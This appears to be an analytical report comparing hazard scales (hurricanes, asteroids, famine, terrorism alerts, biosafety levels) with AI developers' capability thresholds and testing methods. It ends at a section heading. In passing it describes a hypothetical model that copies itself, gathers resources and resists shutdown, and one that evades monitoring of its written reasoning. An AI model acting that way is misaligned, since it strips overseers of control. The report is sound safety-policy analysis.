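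The scale should not be blamed for all of those deaths. Forecasters expected the surge and issued their hurricane watch earlier than usual because of it. Several of the dead had stayed behind after the first evacuation orders, and nobody knows how many stayed because they had heard "Category 2".

The pattern holds over many storms, though. *Continental United States direct Atlantic tropical cyclone fatalities* attributes 36% of direct deaths between 1963 and 2024 to flooding from rain, 33% to storm surge, and about 80% to water of all kinds. Michael Lowry reports that in a recent ten-year period, flooding from rain caused 57% of direct deaths and surge only 11%. Wind and tornadoes caused about one in seven. A scale that replaced wind with surge would therefore also have missed most of the recent deaths.

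In 2010 NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, removed storm surge from the scale and renamed it the Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale. Forecasters kept the wind categories and reported surge separately as a height above ground level, which residents can compare with their front door. Since 2017 they have also issued separate warnings for surge.

### Asteroids

The Torino scale rates a possible asteroid impact from 0 to 10 by combining its probability with the energy it would release. Level 0 means that a collision is effectively impossible or the object is too small to matter. Levels 3 and 4 require at least a 1% chance of collision, with level 3 for impacts that would destroy a locality and level 4 for those that would devastate a region. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen, with higher levels for larger impacts.

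Levels on the Torino Scale don't account for the time remaining before an impact, according to *Torino Scale*, a guide from CNEOS, NASA's asteroid-tracking centre, but the suggested responses do. At level 5, governments may need contingency plans if the encounter is less than ten years away, and at level 6, where the threat is a global catastrophe, if it is less than thirty years away.

On 27 December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 metres wide. Calculations soon showed a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

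| Date | Chance of impact | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2024 | Well below 1% | 1 |
| 27 January 2025 | 1.2% | 3 |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | 3 |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% | 1 |
| 24 February 2025 | 0.004% | 0 |

The responses followed rules that astronomers had agreed in advance. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observatories and space agencies, notifies the United Nations when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. It first did so on 29 January, in *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). The notice gave the probability of impact, the regions at risk and the likely damage, a blast reaching up to 50 kilometres from the impact site. IAWN also explained that the probability could rise to a few tens of percent but would more likely fall below 1%.

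A week later, the network's steering committee set the conditions for its next notices. It would issue another if the chance of impact rose above 10%, the agreed threshold for planning on the ground, or fell below 1% (IAWN, 2025). It would also do so if the chance was still above 1% in April, when the asteroid would become too faint to observe until 2028. A separate group that plans space missions judged it too early to act. The European Space Agency (ESA) expected that group to make recommendations to the UN, and perhaps begin studying spacecraft, if the chance stayed above 1%.

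An asteroid's estimated chance of hitting Earth often rises and then suddenly falls as observations improve. Suppose that, on the day of the encounter, the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on a line 1,000,000 kilometres long that includes Earth. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across, so the chance of a hit is 12,700 / 1,000,000, or 1.3%. Better observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. Once the line is short enough to exclude Earth, the chance drops to zero. In the real calculation, some orbits are more likely than others, but the chance rises and falls in the same way.

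If the estimates are sound, they also limit how often such alarms should grow. 1.3% of all asteroids that reach a 1.3% chance of impact should eventually hit, and so should one in ten of those that go on to reach 10%. At most 13% of the original group can therefore reach 10%, since a larger share would produce too many impacts. CDC's emergence scores for influenza can't be checked this way.

The miss doesn't prove that 3.1% was right, since an event with that probability fails to happen about 31 times in 32. Confidence in the figure comes from the laws of motion and from several centres calculating it separately. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% and ESA's at 2.8% (*Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, 2025), which gives the same Torino level. After the chance fell below 1%, IAWN kept watching to confirm the drop before it issued its all-clear, *Final Notification* (2025).

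The Torino scale also has a written rule for lowering an object's level. Richard Binzel, who devised the scale, told Smithsonian magazine that an object smaller than about 100 metres returns to level 0 once its chance of impact falls below 1 in 1,000. Astronomers had earlier changed the scale's wording to avoid needless alarm. According to Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*, level 2 used to be described as "meriting concern" and is now described as meriting attention only from astronomers.

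### Famine

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which UN agencies, governments and aid organisations run together, rates an area from Phase 1, where most households can feed themselves, to Phase 5, famine. An area is in famine when it passes three cut-offs:

- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished
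- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

The cut-offs make it hard to use the word "famine" loosely, but the third, the death rate, is a lagging indicator. In a district of one million people, it is reached at 200 deaths a day, and survey teams need time to establish that figure. Groups of analysts make the classification, and a review committee checks it. A government or the UN usually announces it, but the announcement does not legally oblige anyone to send food.

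The UN declared famine in two areas of southern Somalia on 20 July 2011, and in four more by early September. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated that food insecurity and famine killed about 258,000 people in southern and central Somalia between October 2010 and April 2012, roughly half of them children under five. Aid agencies commonly say that about half of the deaths occurred before the UN first declared famine.

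FEWS NET, a famine-warning service funded by the United States, had been issuing warnings since the rains failed in late 2010, but donors gave much more after famine was declared. Slow funding was only part of the problem. The armed group al-Shabaab barred many aid agencies from areas it controlled, and American counter-terrorism law discouraged others from working there.

Many donors waited for Phase 5, even though Phase 4 ("emergency") already calls for urgent action to save lives. When forecasts warned of famine in Somalia again in 2017, donors responded sooner and on a larger scale, and the UN never had to declare one. Better access and a different drought may explain some of the improvement.

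The IPC also has a rule for missing data, because surveyors often can't work in a war. It can classify an area on "reasonable evidence" if data confirm two of the cut-offs and analysts can infer the third. The review committee used this rule for Gaza Governorate in August 2025, when it inferred the death rate. Israel's government rejected the finding.

### Terrorism

In March 2002 the US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System, a scale of five colours from green ("low") to red ("severe"). Under the presidential directive that created it, officials were to choose the colour by qualitative assessment rather than calculation. They were to consider how credible, specific and imminent a threat was, whether other sources supported it, and how grave an attack would be. The attorney general set the colour until 2003, when the secretary of homeland security took over. Federal agencies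 had to prepare protective measures for each level, while states, cities and companies could choose their own.

The national level started at yellow and never dropped to blue or green. It rose to orange five times between September 2002 and January 2004. Air travel in the United States stayed at orange from August 2006 until the system ended in 2011, and passengers could not tell whether anything had changed during that time.

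Each rise in the alert level cost money. In March 2003, at the start of the war in Iraq, the US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were spending an extra $70 million a week on security. Officials gave the public a colour and general advice to be watchful, but usually didn't say where or how an attack might happen or what in particular to do. Because the evidence was secret, people also had to trust the officials who set the level. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, wrote in 2009 that colleagues had pressed him to raise it just before the 2004 election and that he had wondered whether politics was the reason. Others who took part denied that it was.

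A task force concluded in 2009 that the public had lost confidence in the system, and in April 2011 the department replaced it with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which has two alert levels, "elevated" and "imminent". Each alert is supposed to describe the threat, recommend steps to take and carry an expiry date. The old scale had always been in effect, but the conditions for issuing an alert under the new system were so strict that the department issued none in the first four years. In December 2015 it added a less urgent "bulletin".

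### Laboratories

Biosafety levels, the model for Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, are sets of precautions for laboratories that handle microbes. American guidance has described four levels since 1984.

| Level | Typical agents | Precautions, each added to those above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Basic good practice, hand-washing |
| 2 | *Salmonella*, hepatitis B virus | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates splashes or aerosols |
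| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Sealed rooms with inward airflow, all work with the agent in cabinets |
| 4 | Ebola and Marburg viruses | Full-body suits with their own air supply, or fully enclosed cabinets; isolated facilities |

A laboratory chooses the biosafety level before work begins, with advice from its institution's biosafety committee. The committee considers how the agent infects people, how ill it makes them, whether a vaccine or treatment exists, and which procedures the scientists plan to use. For common agents, published guidance recommends a level. Those recommendations draw on a long record of accidents. Robert Pike had compiled 3,921 cases of laboratory-acquired infection by 1976.

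The method works less well when nobody knows which agent a sample contains. In 1967 workers in Marburg, Frankfurt and Belgrade handled tissue from African monkeys, some of them to produce polio vaccine. The monkeys carried an unknown virus, now called Marburg virus. It infected 31 people, including some who caught it from patients, and killed seven. Biosafety levels did not exist then, but a committee working from a list of known agents would have had no reason to assign the work the highest level.

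The present guidance partly deals with this by using what is known about a microbe's relatives. If a new microbe closely resembles one that requires level 4, scientists must use level 4 until they have enough data to confirm or change that. In early 2020, the CDC advised laboratories to grow the new coronavirus only at level 3. At the time, scientists knew little about it beyond its genome, its first patients and its relation to the SARS virus.

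An AI developer is more often in the position of the workers in Marburg than of a tuberculosis laboratory. Each new model is like a new biological agent, and the developer has to find out what it can do after making it. The previous model is some guide, but developers train the next one to do more. Anthropic's first policy reflected this difficulty by describing levels 2 and 3 and leaving level 4 for later. Biosafety precautions also mainly keep an agent inside a building, whereas a developer that sells access to a model lets outsiders use it and so needs safeguards that still work during use.

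### Comparing the systems

The last row of the table gives the usual arrangement in AI safety frameworks.

| System | What people measure | When | Who declares | Fixed response | Basis for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear emergency classes | Instrument readings, plant conditions | During the event, before most of the harm | Plant operator, under approved rules | Yes, for each class | Reactor physics, past accidents |
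| Saffir-Simpson | Wind speed | Before and during landfall | National Hurricane Center | None | Atmospheric physics, many past storms |
| Torino scale | Probability and energy of impact | Years ahead | Astronomers, from agreed calculations | Notices to the UN at agreed probabilities | Laws of motion, past impacts |
| Famine classification | Food, malnutrition, deaths | Largely after harm has begun | Analysts and a review committee; UN or government announces | None that binds donors | Past famines |
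| Colour-coded terrorism alerts | Officials' reading of intelligence | Before an attack | One cabinet member | For federal agencies only | Few attacks, by opponents who adapt |
| Biosafety levels | Properties of a known agent, planned procedures | Before work begins | Laboratory and its biosafety committee | Yes, for each level | Record of infections |
| AI safety frameworks | Results of tests on the model | Usually before release | Usually the developer | Varies by company | No catastrophes; little theory |

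### Design rules

The trigger should be something the person on duty can check, and it should come with a deadline. Nuclear operators can compare a drywell reading with a threshold and have 15 minutes to act on it. An AI evaluation takes days or weeks and ends in a judgement, so the deadline would have to be longer. A developer could still state which results meet the trigger, who signs the decision, and how soon after the last test they must sign it.

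Whoever designs a scale should check whether it measures every important route to harm. Hurricane Ike's rating measured wind but not water, which was the greater danger. NOAA fixed this by publishing a separate measurement for water instead of combining the two into one number. An AI model that could help attackers in two different ways likewise needs two ratings.

Somalia illustrates why responders should act on leading indicators. A strict definition of famine that includes deaths helps establish whether a famine has taken place, but it is met too late to guide decisions about when to send aid. An AI threshold that required proof of a successful attack would have the same problem. The top alert level can keep a demanding definition as long as expensive preparations begin at a lower level.

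A scale also needs rules for lowering the level. Astronomers had agreed on the 1% threshold in advance, and the asteroid 2024 YR4 went from level 3 to 0 within a week, whereas American air travel stayed at orange for more than four years. Lowering a level will be harder for AI because a model that has a dangerous skill keeps it, while an asteroid that is going to miss was never dangerous. A framework could specify in advance other reasons for lowering the level, such as better tests showing that the skill was weaker than it looked, or a new vaccine that reduces what an attacker could achieve with it.

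The colour-coded system shows why each level needs its own instructions, addressed to particular people. Its orange level left most people to work out for themselves what to do, and many reasonably did nothing. A general emergency at a reactor, by contrast, starts protective measures that planners have already chosen for the neighbourhood. The colour-coded system also relied on one official and on secret evidence, while NASA and ESA separately calculated the risk from the asteroid 2024 YR4 and published their results. AI test details can be too dangerous to publish in full, but a second group can examine them in confidence.

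The biosafety rule for related microbes supports the cautious default that several AI companies adopted in 2025 for new models whose danger is still unclear. The default works only if someone runs the tests that could lower the level.

None of these rules establishes how likely harm is at a given measurement. Astronomers can calculate an orbit from laws that have held for centuries, and they can estimate the damage from Tunguska in Siberia, where an object probably about the size of 2024 YR4 flattened some 2,000 square kilometres of forest in 1908. Nuclear engineers know how fuel melts, and weather forecasters have records of thousands of storms. AI developers have no comparable theory for converting a test score into a probability of catastrophe. For misuse, they are most like the officials who set the colour-coded terrorism alerts, because the outcome depends on what hostile people decide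 to do and how they react to defences. But developers can gather better evidence than those officials could, because they can rerun the same test on a model, change one condition at a time and let outsiders repeat it.

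## Turning a feared harm into a threshold that can be tested

A developer can work backwards from a catastrophe to a test even if it can't calculate the probability of the catastrophe from a test score. It has to decide how much harm counts and what probability of that harm is acceptable, identify the obstacle that a model would remove for an attacker, and describe the skill needed to remove it precisely enough to test. Most published frameworks include a harm and a skill but give much less detail about the acceptable probability.

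### How much harm counts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set this threshold high to keep attention on the worst outcomes, and it handles lesser harms through its other safety work.

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is severe and meets four other conditions. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, and tests that closely follow the potential for that harm. The harm must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The testing condition excludes any danger that nobody yet knows how to measure, however severe it is. OpenAI puts such dangers on a secondary list for research. One of them is a model that copies itself, gathers resources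 and resists shutdown.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The two definitions also weigh lives against money differently. The framework's figures imply $20 million a death, while the lowest reading of OpenAI's own definition of severe harm, 2,000 deaths or $200 billion, implies $100 million. The higher rate makes it harder for a cyberattack, which mostly does financial damage, to count as severe.

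Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, is at the other end of the range. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as referring to damage far beyond that of Covid-19, which killed millions of people. Two companies that both say "catastrophic" may mean death tolls that differ by a factor of 100,000.

### How likely the harm may be

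No safeguard brings the probability of a disaster to zero, so somebody has to decide how much probability to accept. Regulators in older industries have set explicit limits. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. For a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, that allows one such failure every twenty years on average.

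British nuclear regulators use two limits to judge the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to an individual member of the public. They consider a risk above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

An AI developer can't use the British numbers as they are, because a limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish many small accidents from one rare catastrophe. The expected deaths below the two dams have the same problem. When regulators limit deaths, they more often set several pairs of probability and severity than a single expected value, which lets them be stricter about the largest disasters.

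Koessler and colleagues proposed using risk thresholds indirectly. A company would set a risk threshold, model how an AI system could lead to harm, and look for the capability level at which the estimated risk exceeds the threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company makes its day-to-day decisions by testing whether a system has reached it. American nuclear regulators similarly use numerical safety goals to judge whether plants need new general requirements.

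A limit stated in expected deaths or dollars lets a company apply the same standard to cyber and biological risks. If it sets the two thresholds separately, it may accept a hundred times more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Fixing the limit beforehand also makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the estimated risk is acceptable.

But risk estimates are still unreliable, as the Frontier Model Forum also argues, and a strict limit gives the company a reason to produce low ones. For both reasons, Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A company can also get low results on capability tests by testing a model half-heartedly, so the incentive to produce low estimates is a better reason to have outsiders do the estimating than to limit the role of risk thresholds.

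In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a skill could possibly lead to large-scale harm, without asking how likely it was to do so. A threshold that ignores likelihood can be too lax, but it can also be too strict, for example when few attackers could get access to the model or when society has good defences.

### Tracing the path to the harm

Threat modelling, which Koessler and colleagues prefer to call risk modelling, means writing down the steps between a model and a harm. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues use six stages: planning, acquiring material, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it, and evading screening and detection. An attacker who must pass every stage succeeds with probability

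*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ,

where each *p* is the chance of passing that stage after passing all the earlier ones.

The formula limits how much help with a single stage can raise an attacker's overall chance of success. A model that guarantees success at one stage raises the overall chance by only 11% if attackers already pass that stage nine times in ten, but raises it tenfold if they pass one time in ten. A developer therefore needs to know which stage stops most attackers, because even excellent answers about a stage that hardly anyone fails may add little danger.

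Chatbots mainly supply missing information, which matters most in planning and in parts of enhancement. Acquisition and delivery also involve physical barriers, and preparation depends on practical skill usually learned by doing. Even a large improvement at the planning stage may therefore leave the whole attack very unlikely. Anterola and colleagues note that existing tests concentrate on the informational stages, and that there are no agreed AI tests for preparation and delivery.

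The multiplied figure can be too low for two reasons. First, attackers often have a choice of routes through a stage. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, an attacker who can try them all has a 27% chance of success, and an estimate based on one route would miss most of that. Second, the calculation covers only the paths somebody has thought of, and Koessler and colleagues consider a complete list extremely difficult to draw up for a technology with as many uses as AI.

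### An example with numbers

Suppose that 100 groups a year attempt a certain attack. It has four stages, and each stops nine groups in ten, so an attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%. A successful attack kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is

100 × 0.0001 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year.

Now a company releases a model that gets every group through one of the stages. The chance of success rises to 0.1% and the expected toll to 1,000 deaths a year.

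In most years nobody dies, with or without the model. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about 1% without the model and 9.5% with it. Even if everyone has the model, there is a 37% chance that ten years pass without a successful attack.

All of this depends on the figure of 100 attempts, which is the hardest to check because plotters work in secret and many give up before anyone notices them.

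| Attempts a year | Expected deaths without the model | Expected deaths with it | Deaths added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |

A tenfold error in the number of attempts changes the expected toll as much as the model does. Ten attempts a year with the model have the same expected toll as 100 without it. If a government allowed at most 500 added deaths a year, the company could release the model under the assumptions in the first row of the table but not under those in the second, even though the model's test results would be the same in both cases.

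But the model multiplies the toll by ten in every row. A company can therefore set a threshold for how much a model improves an attacker's chances without knowing the number of attempts. It would need that number to set a threshold for added harm, which is presumably what the public cares about. The multiplier can also mislead if the model changes how many people try. A group that would have dismissed the attack as hopeless might attempt it with a capable assistant.

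### What the companies have written

The following thresholds are paraphrased from OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and Anthropic's policy. Anterola and colleagues quote the Google DeepMind thresholds and Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) describes Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

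| Danger | Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
| Biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish with laboratory equipment and no human help |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
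| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help stronger groups, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to do the same with weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19 |
| Biological and other unconventional weapons | Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI, High | Automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in real operations |
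| Cyberattacks | OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Cyberattacks | Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Automated AI research | OpenAI, High | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
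| Automated AI research | OpenAI, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or cut the time for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic | Double the pace at which AI capabilities improve |

Some of this wording is already changing. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its framework, though it still applied the Critical cyber threshold to a model in September. The CB-2 wording comes from version 3.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated April 2026. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3 a month later, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

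OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describe the harm that would follow. The same model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, for instance if its developer lets so few people use it that it adds little expected harm. Anthropic had no cyber threshold when Anterola and colleagues made their comparison in July 2026. It had named the danger in version 2.2 of its policy but said the threshold and safeguards were not yet clear, and it dropped the category in version 3.0.

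Anthropic and OpenAI measure similar things for automated research but set different thresholds. If AI tripled the pace of progress, it would pass Anthropic's threshold, but OpenAI's Critical level requires either a fivefold speed-up or a model that works as a superhuman scientist. OpenAI calls the superhuman scientist a leading indicator and the speed-up a lagging one, because the company could confirm the speed-up only after it had lasted several months. Anthropic, by contrast, declared its own threshold met in November 2026 on the basis of models it expected to build.

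The European code of practice asks each company to define its own risk tiers. OpenAI's second and third tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons repeat its High and Critical levels almost word for word. It added a first tier for models that offer little more than public sources do. For loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, the middle tier includes the ability to evade monitoring of the model's written reasoning. The top tier describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and that monitoring can't reliably catch. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. It has no worked-out tiers for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, and thinks monitoring after release suits that danger better than testing beforehand.

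The severity line in this document is at least forty times lower in deaths than the one in the Preparedness Framework, and two hundred times lower in money. If OpenAI had derived its capability thresholds from the severity of the harm, a difference that large should have changed them. Their wording barely changed, which suggests that OpenAI chose the skills first and that the severity figures had little influence on where it set the thresholds.

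### Words and baselines that leave the result open

Both of Anthropic's weapons thresholds use the word "significantly", which has proved hard to apply. In April 2026 the company wrote that, on a literal reading, many existing models gave significant help to people working on novel weapons. It said this reading didn't match the risk it had in mind, concluded that its new model had not reached CB-2, and said it would probably change the wording. It also found the lower threshold, CB-1, too loosely specified to judge with confidence. Anthropic deserves some credit for saying so in public, but the wording did not settle whether the model had reached the thresholds.

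A number would help only if the company also said what it measures. In the invented example, a model that raised the chance of success from 0.01% to 0.02% would double the expected deaths, but only one more attempt in 10,000 would succeed. Whether that increase is "significant" depends on whether the reader considers the ratio or the difference.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds contain similar words, such as "reasonably hardened" and "many". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the Critical level more plainly as exploiting many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The framework's own wording, "without human intervention", is stricter. A model that needed two hints during a week-long attack would meet the description in *Path to Astra* but arguably not the one in the framework.

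The baseline can matter even more than the adjective. Suppose 100 novices attempt a laboratory task, and 10 succeed with the tools of 2021, 20 with today's internet, 28 with the best models already on the market, and 30 with the new model. The new model triples the success rate compared with 2021, raises it by half compared with the internet alone, and makes almost no difference compared with its competitors.

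OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares novices who have the model with novices who have unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, whereas OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't name one. A fixed baseline keeps a gradual increase in danger from going unnoticed. If each generation of models raised the success rate by a fifth, a company that always compared a model with its predecessor might never see a significant increase, yet after ten generations the rate would be about six times as high. But the baseline gets harder to reproduce each year, because testers have to keep newer AI tools away from the comparison group.

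There is a reasonable case for measuring a model's risk relative to competitors' models, since holding back a new model may protect nobody if anyone can download an equally capable one from another company. But every developer can make that argument about the others, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk this way could let standards slip across the whole industry.

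The definition of the user also leaves room for interpretation. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of a basic technical background. A computer science graduate fits Anthropic's description but perhaps not OpenAI's, since the degree may not be relevant to biology. A model that guides a novice through a procedure may be useless to a trained virologist who already knows it. A model may also speed up expert work that a novice couldn't begin. A test with one group therefore can't replace a test with the other.

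### A common threshold for several companies

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds for every company and a shared way of measuring them. Companies could still set stricter thresholds. The proposal covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated research, but it is much more developed for some of these than for others.

As in the invented example, the paper estimates the expected harm from cyberattacks by multiplying attempts, chance of success and harm per success for each kind of attacker, then adding up the results. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, plausibly between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Public access to a model as skilled as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what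 public access allows. Using the model only inside the company would clearly achieve this, but giving it to vetted customers might not.

These dollar figures can't support strong conclusions. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose many of the inputs themselves, including how far each form of restricted access reduces exposure. About 73% of the $68 billion comes from phishing and other common crime. Defenders can also use AI against these crimes, but the calculation leaves that out. The remaining $18 billion is still far above the $1 billion threshold in California's law, but that threshold refers to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small ones. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch and treat the comparison as a rough guide to scale.

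The proposed cyber threshold relies on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network rather than on the calculation. A model reaches the lowest threshold if it completes the whole attack at least once within 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The first models to do so were GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 according to an April report and in 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. Only OpenAI had a cyber threshold that called for a response.

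Fixing the budget is sensible, because models get further when testers let them work for longer. The statistical rule is less convincing. To avoid depending on one lucky run, the paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval it specifies, a single success is always enough to meet that requirement. For one success in ten attempts, the lower end is about 0.25%. The threshold also becomes easier to reach as the number of attempts grows. A model that completes the attack 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of reaching it in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Requiring the lower end to exceed, say, 5% would fix this, but somebody would then have to defend the choice of 5%, which the rule was meant to avoid.

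The paper proposes no threshold for biological weapons. It sets out the stages of an attack but assigns no values to the number of attempts or the deaths per successful attempt, because the evidence is too limited. For automated research, it proposes looking for a break in the trend of AI progress rather than estimating expected harm. Developers and auditors would agree on a measure of progress, establish the past trend, and check whether a new model departs from it. According to Anterola and colleagues, this threshold would cover the wording of all three companies. It would show that AI development had sped up, which is easier to establish than the consequences of that speedup.

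### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance (the most risk it will accept) in terms of probability and severity. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions.

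The grades measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Several frameworks have changed since they were graded. Standards from industries with decades of accident records are also demanding for a young field. But inexperience doesn't explain all of the gap, since a company could score 54% by copying its peers' best practice on every criterion.

A company that doesn't state a risk tolerance still has one, because its thresholds and safeguards let some risk through. Outsiders can't dispute an unstated figure, and they may not notice when the company raises it.

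Choosing the figure requires value judgements that better measurement cannot settle. Suppose everybody agreed that the model in the invented example would add 900 expected deaths a year but save 2,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research. Someone who simply counts lives would release it. Someone else could accept the same figures and still object that the people who could die in an attack never agreed to the risk, or that a single catastrophe damages a society in ways a yearly average doesn't show. Koessler and colleagues identify three such judgements: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on reducing risk, and what to do when the estimates themselves are uncertain. They conclude that regulators are the most legitimate body to set the limits, but also encourage companies to experiment with their own.

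OpenAI has publicly accepted part of this argument. In September 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it wrote that whether to let AI systems improve themselves must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". Two months later its leaders proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and said that society has to decide where to set them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

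Legislators have so far specified how severe a harm must be, but not how likely. California's law sets the severity at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but describes the probability only as a "foreseeable and material" risk. Politicians may have good reason to avoid putting a number on acceptable deaths, though aviation and nuclear regulators have done so. A regulator that sets a numerical limit would also have to say which assumptions companies must use to calculate whether they meet it. Otherwise, as long as plausible estimates of the attempts per year range from 10 to 1,000, a company can choose the estimate that keeps it under almost any limit.

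## Measuring a dangerous capability before an incident

After describing a dangerous skill, a company has to find out whether a particular model has it. The tests differ in how closely they resemble the feared harm. A set of virology questions is quick to run but involves no laboratory work, whereas a trial with novices in a laboratory takes months and comes much closer to what an attacker would have to do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview of industry practice, describes a rough order in which developers begin with quick comparisons between models and go on to slower tests if the quick ones can't show that the danger is low.

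### Four kinds of test

| Kind of test | What it measures | Time needed | What it leaves out of severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Knowledge and reasoning on paper | Days | Whether anyone could act on the answers; the toll of an attack |
| Single hard step | Whether the model gets past one obstacle that stops most attackers | Days to a few weeks | The other obstacles; the toll |
| Simulated attack | Whether the model can carry out many steps in a row | Hours to days for each attempt | Defenders' reactions; how many targets exist; the damage after a break-in |
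| Controlled trial with people | How much better people do with the model than without it | Months | How many people would try; whether they could get materials; the toll |

Question sets, or benchmarks, are mostly useful for comparing models. WMDP, for example, tests knowledge that could be useful for biological, chemical or computer attacks. If a new model scores consistently below one that its developer has already judged safe, the developer can usually stop testing. A high score is harder to interpret, because some of the questions may have been in the model's training data and because experts wrote them in technical language that a novice wouldn't know how to use.

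To test a single hard step, experts name an obstacle, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed, and testers check whether the model gets past it. In computer security, the usual test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a small target and retrieve hidden text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades these exercises by difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and that a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

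Developers often compare the result with what a human expert can do. If novices with the model still do far worse than an expert, the developer concludes that the obstacle remains. This assumes that people well below expert level can't do severe harm, that the experts named the right obstacle, and that attackers use one model at a time. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of one model that is good at ideas and another that is good at practical details. Together they might complete a step that neither could complete alone.

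### A simulated attack on a company network

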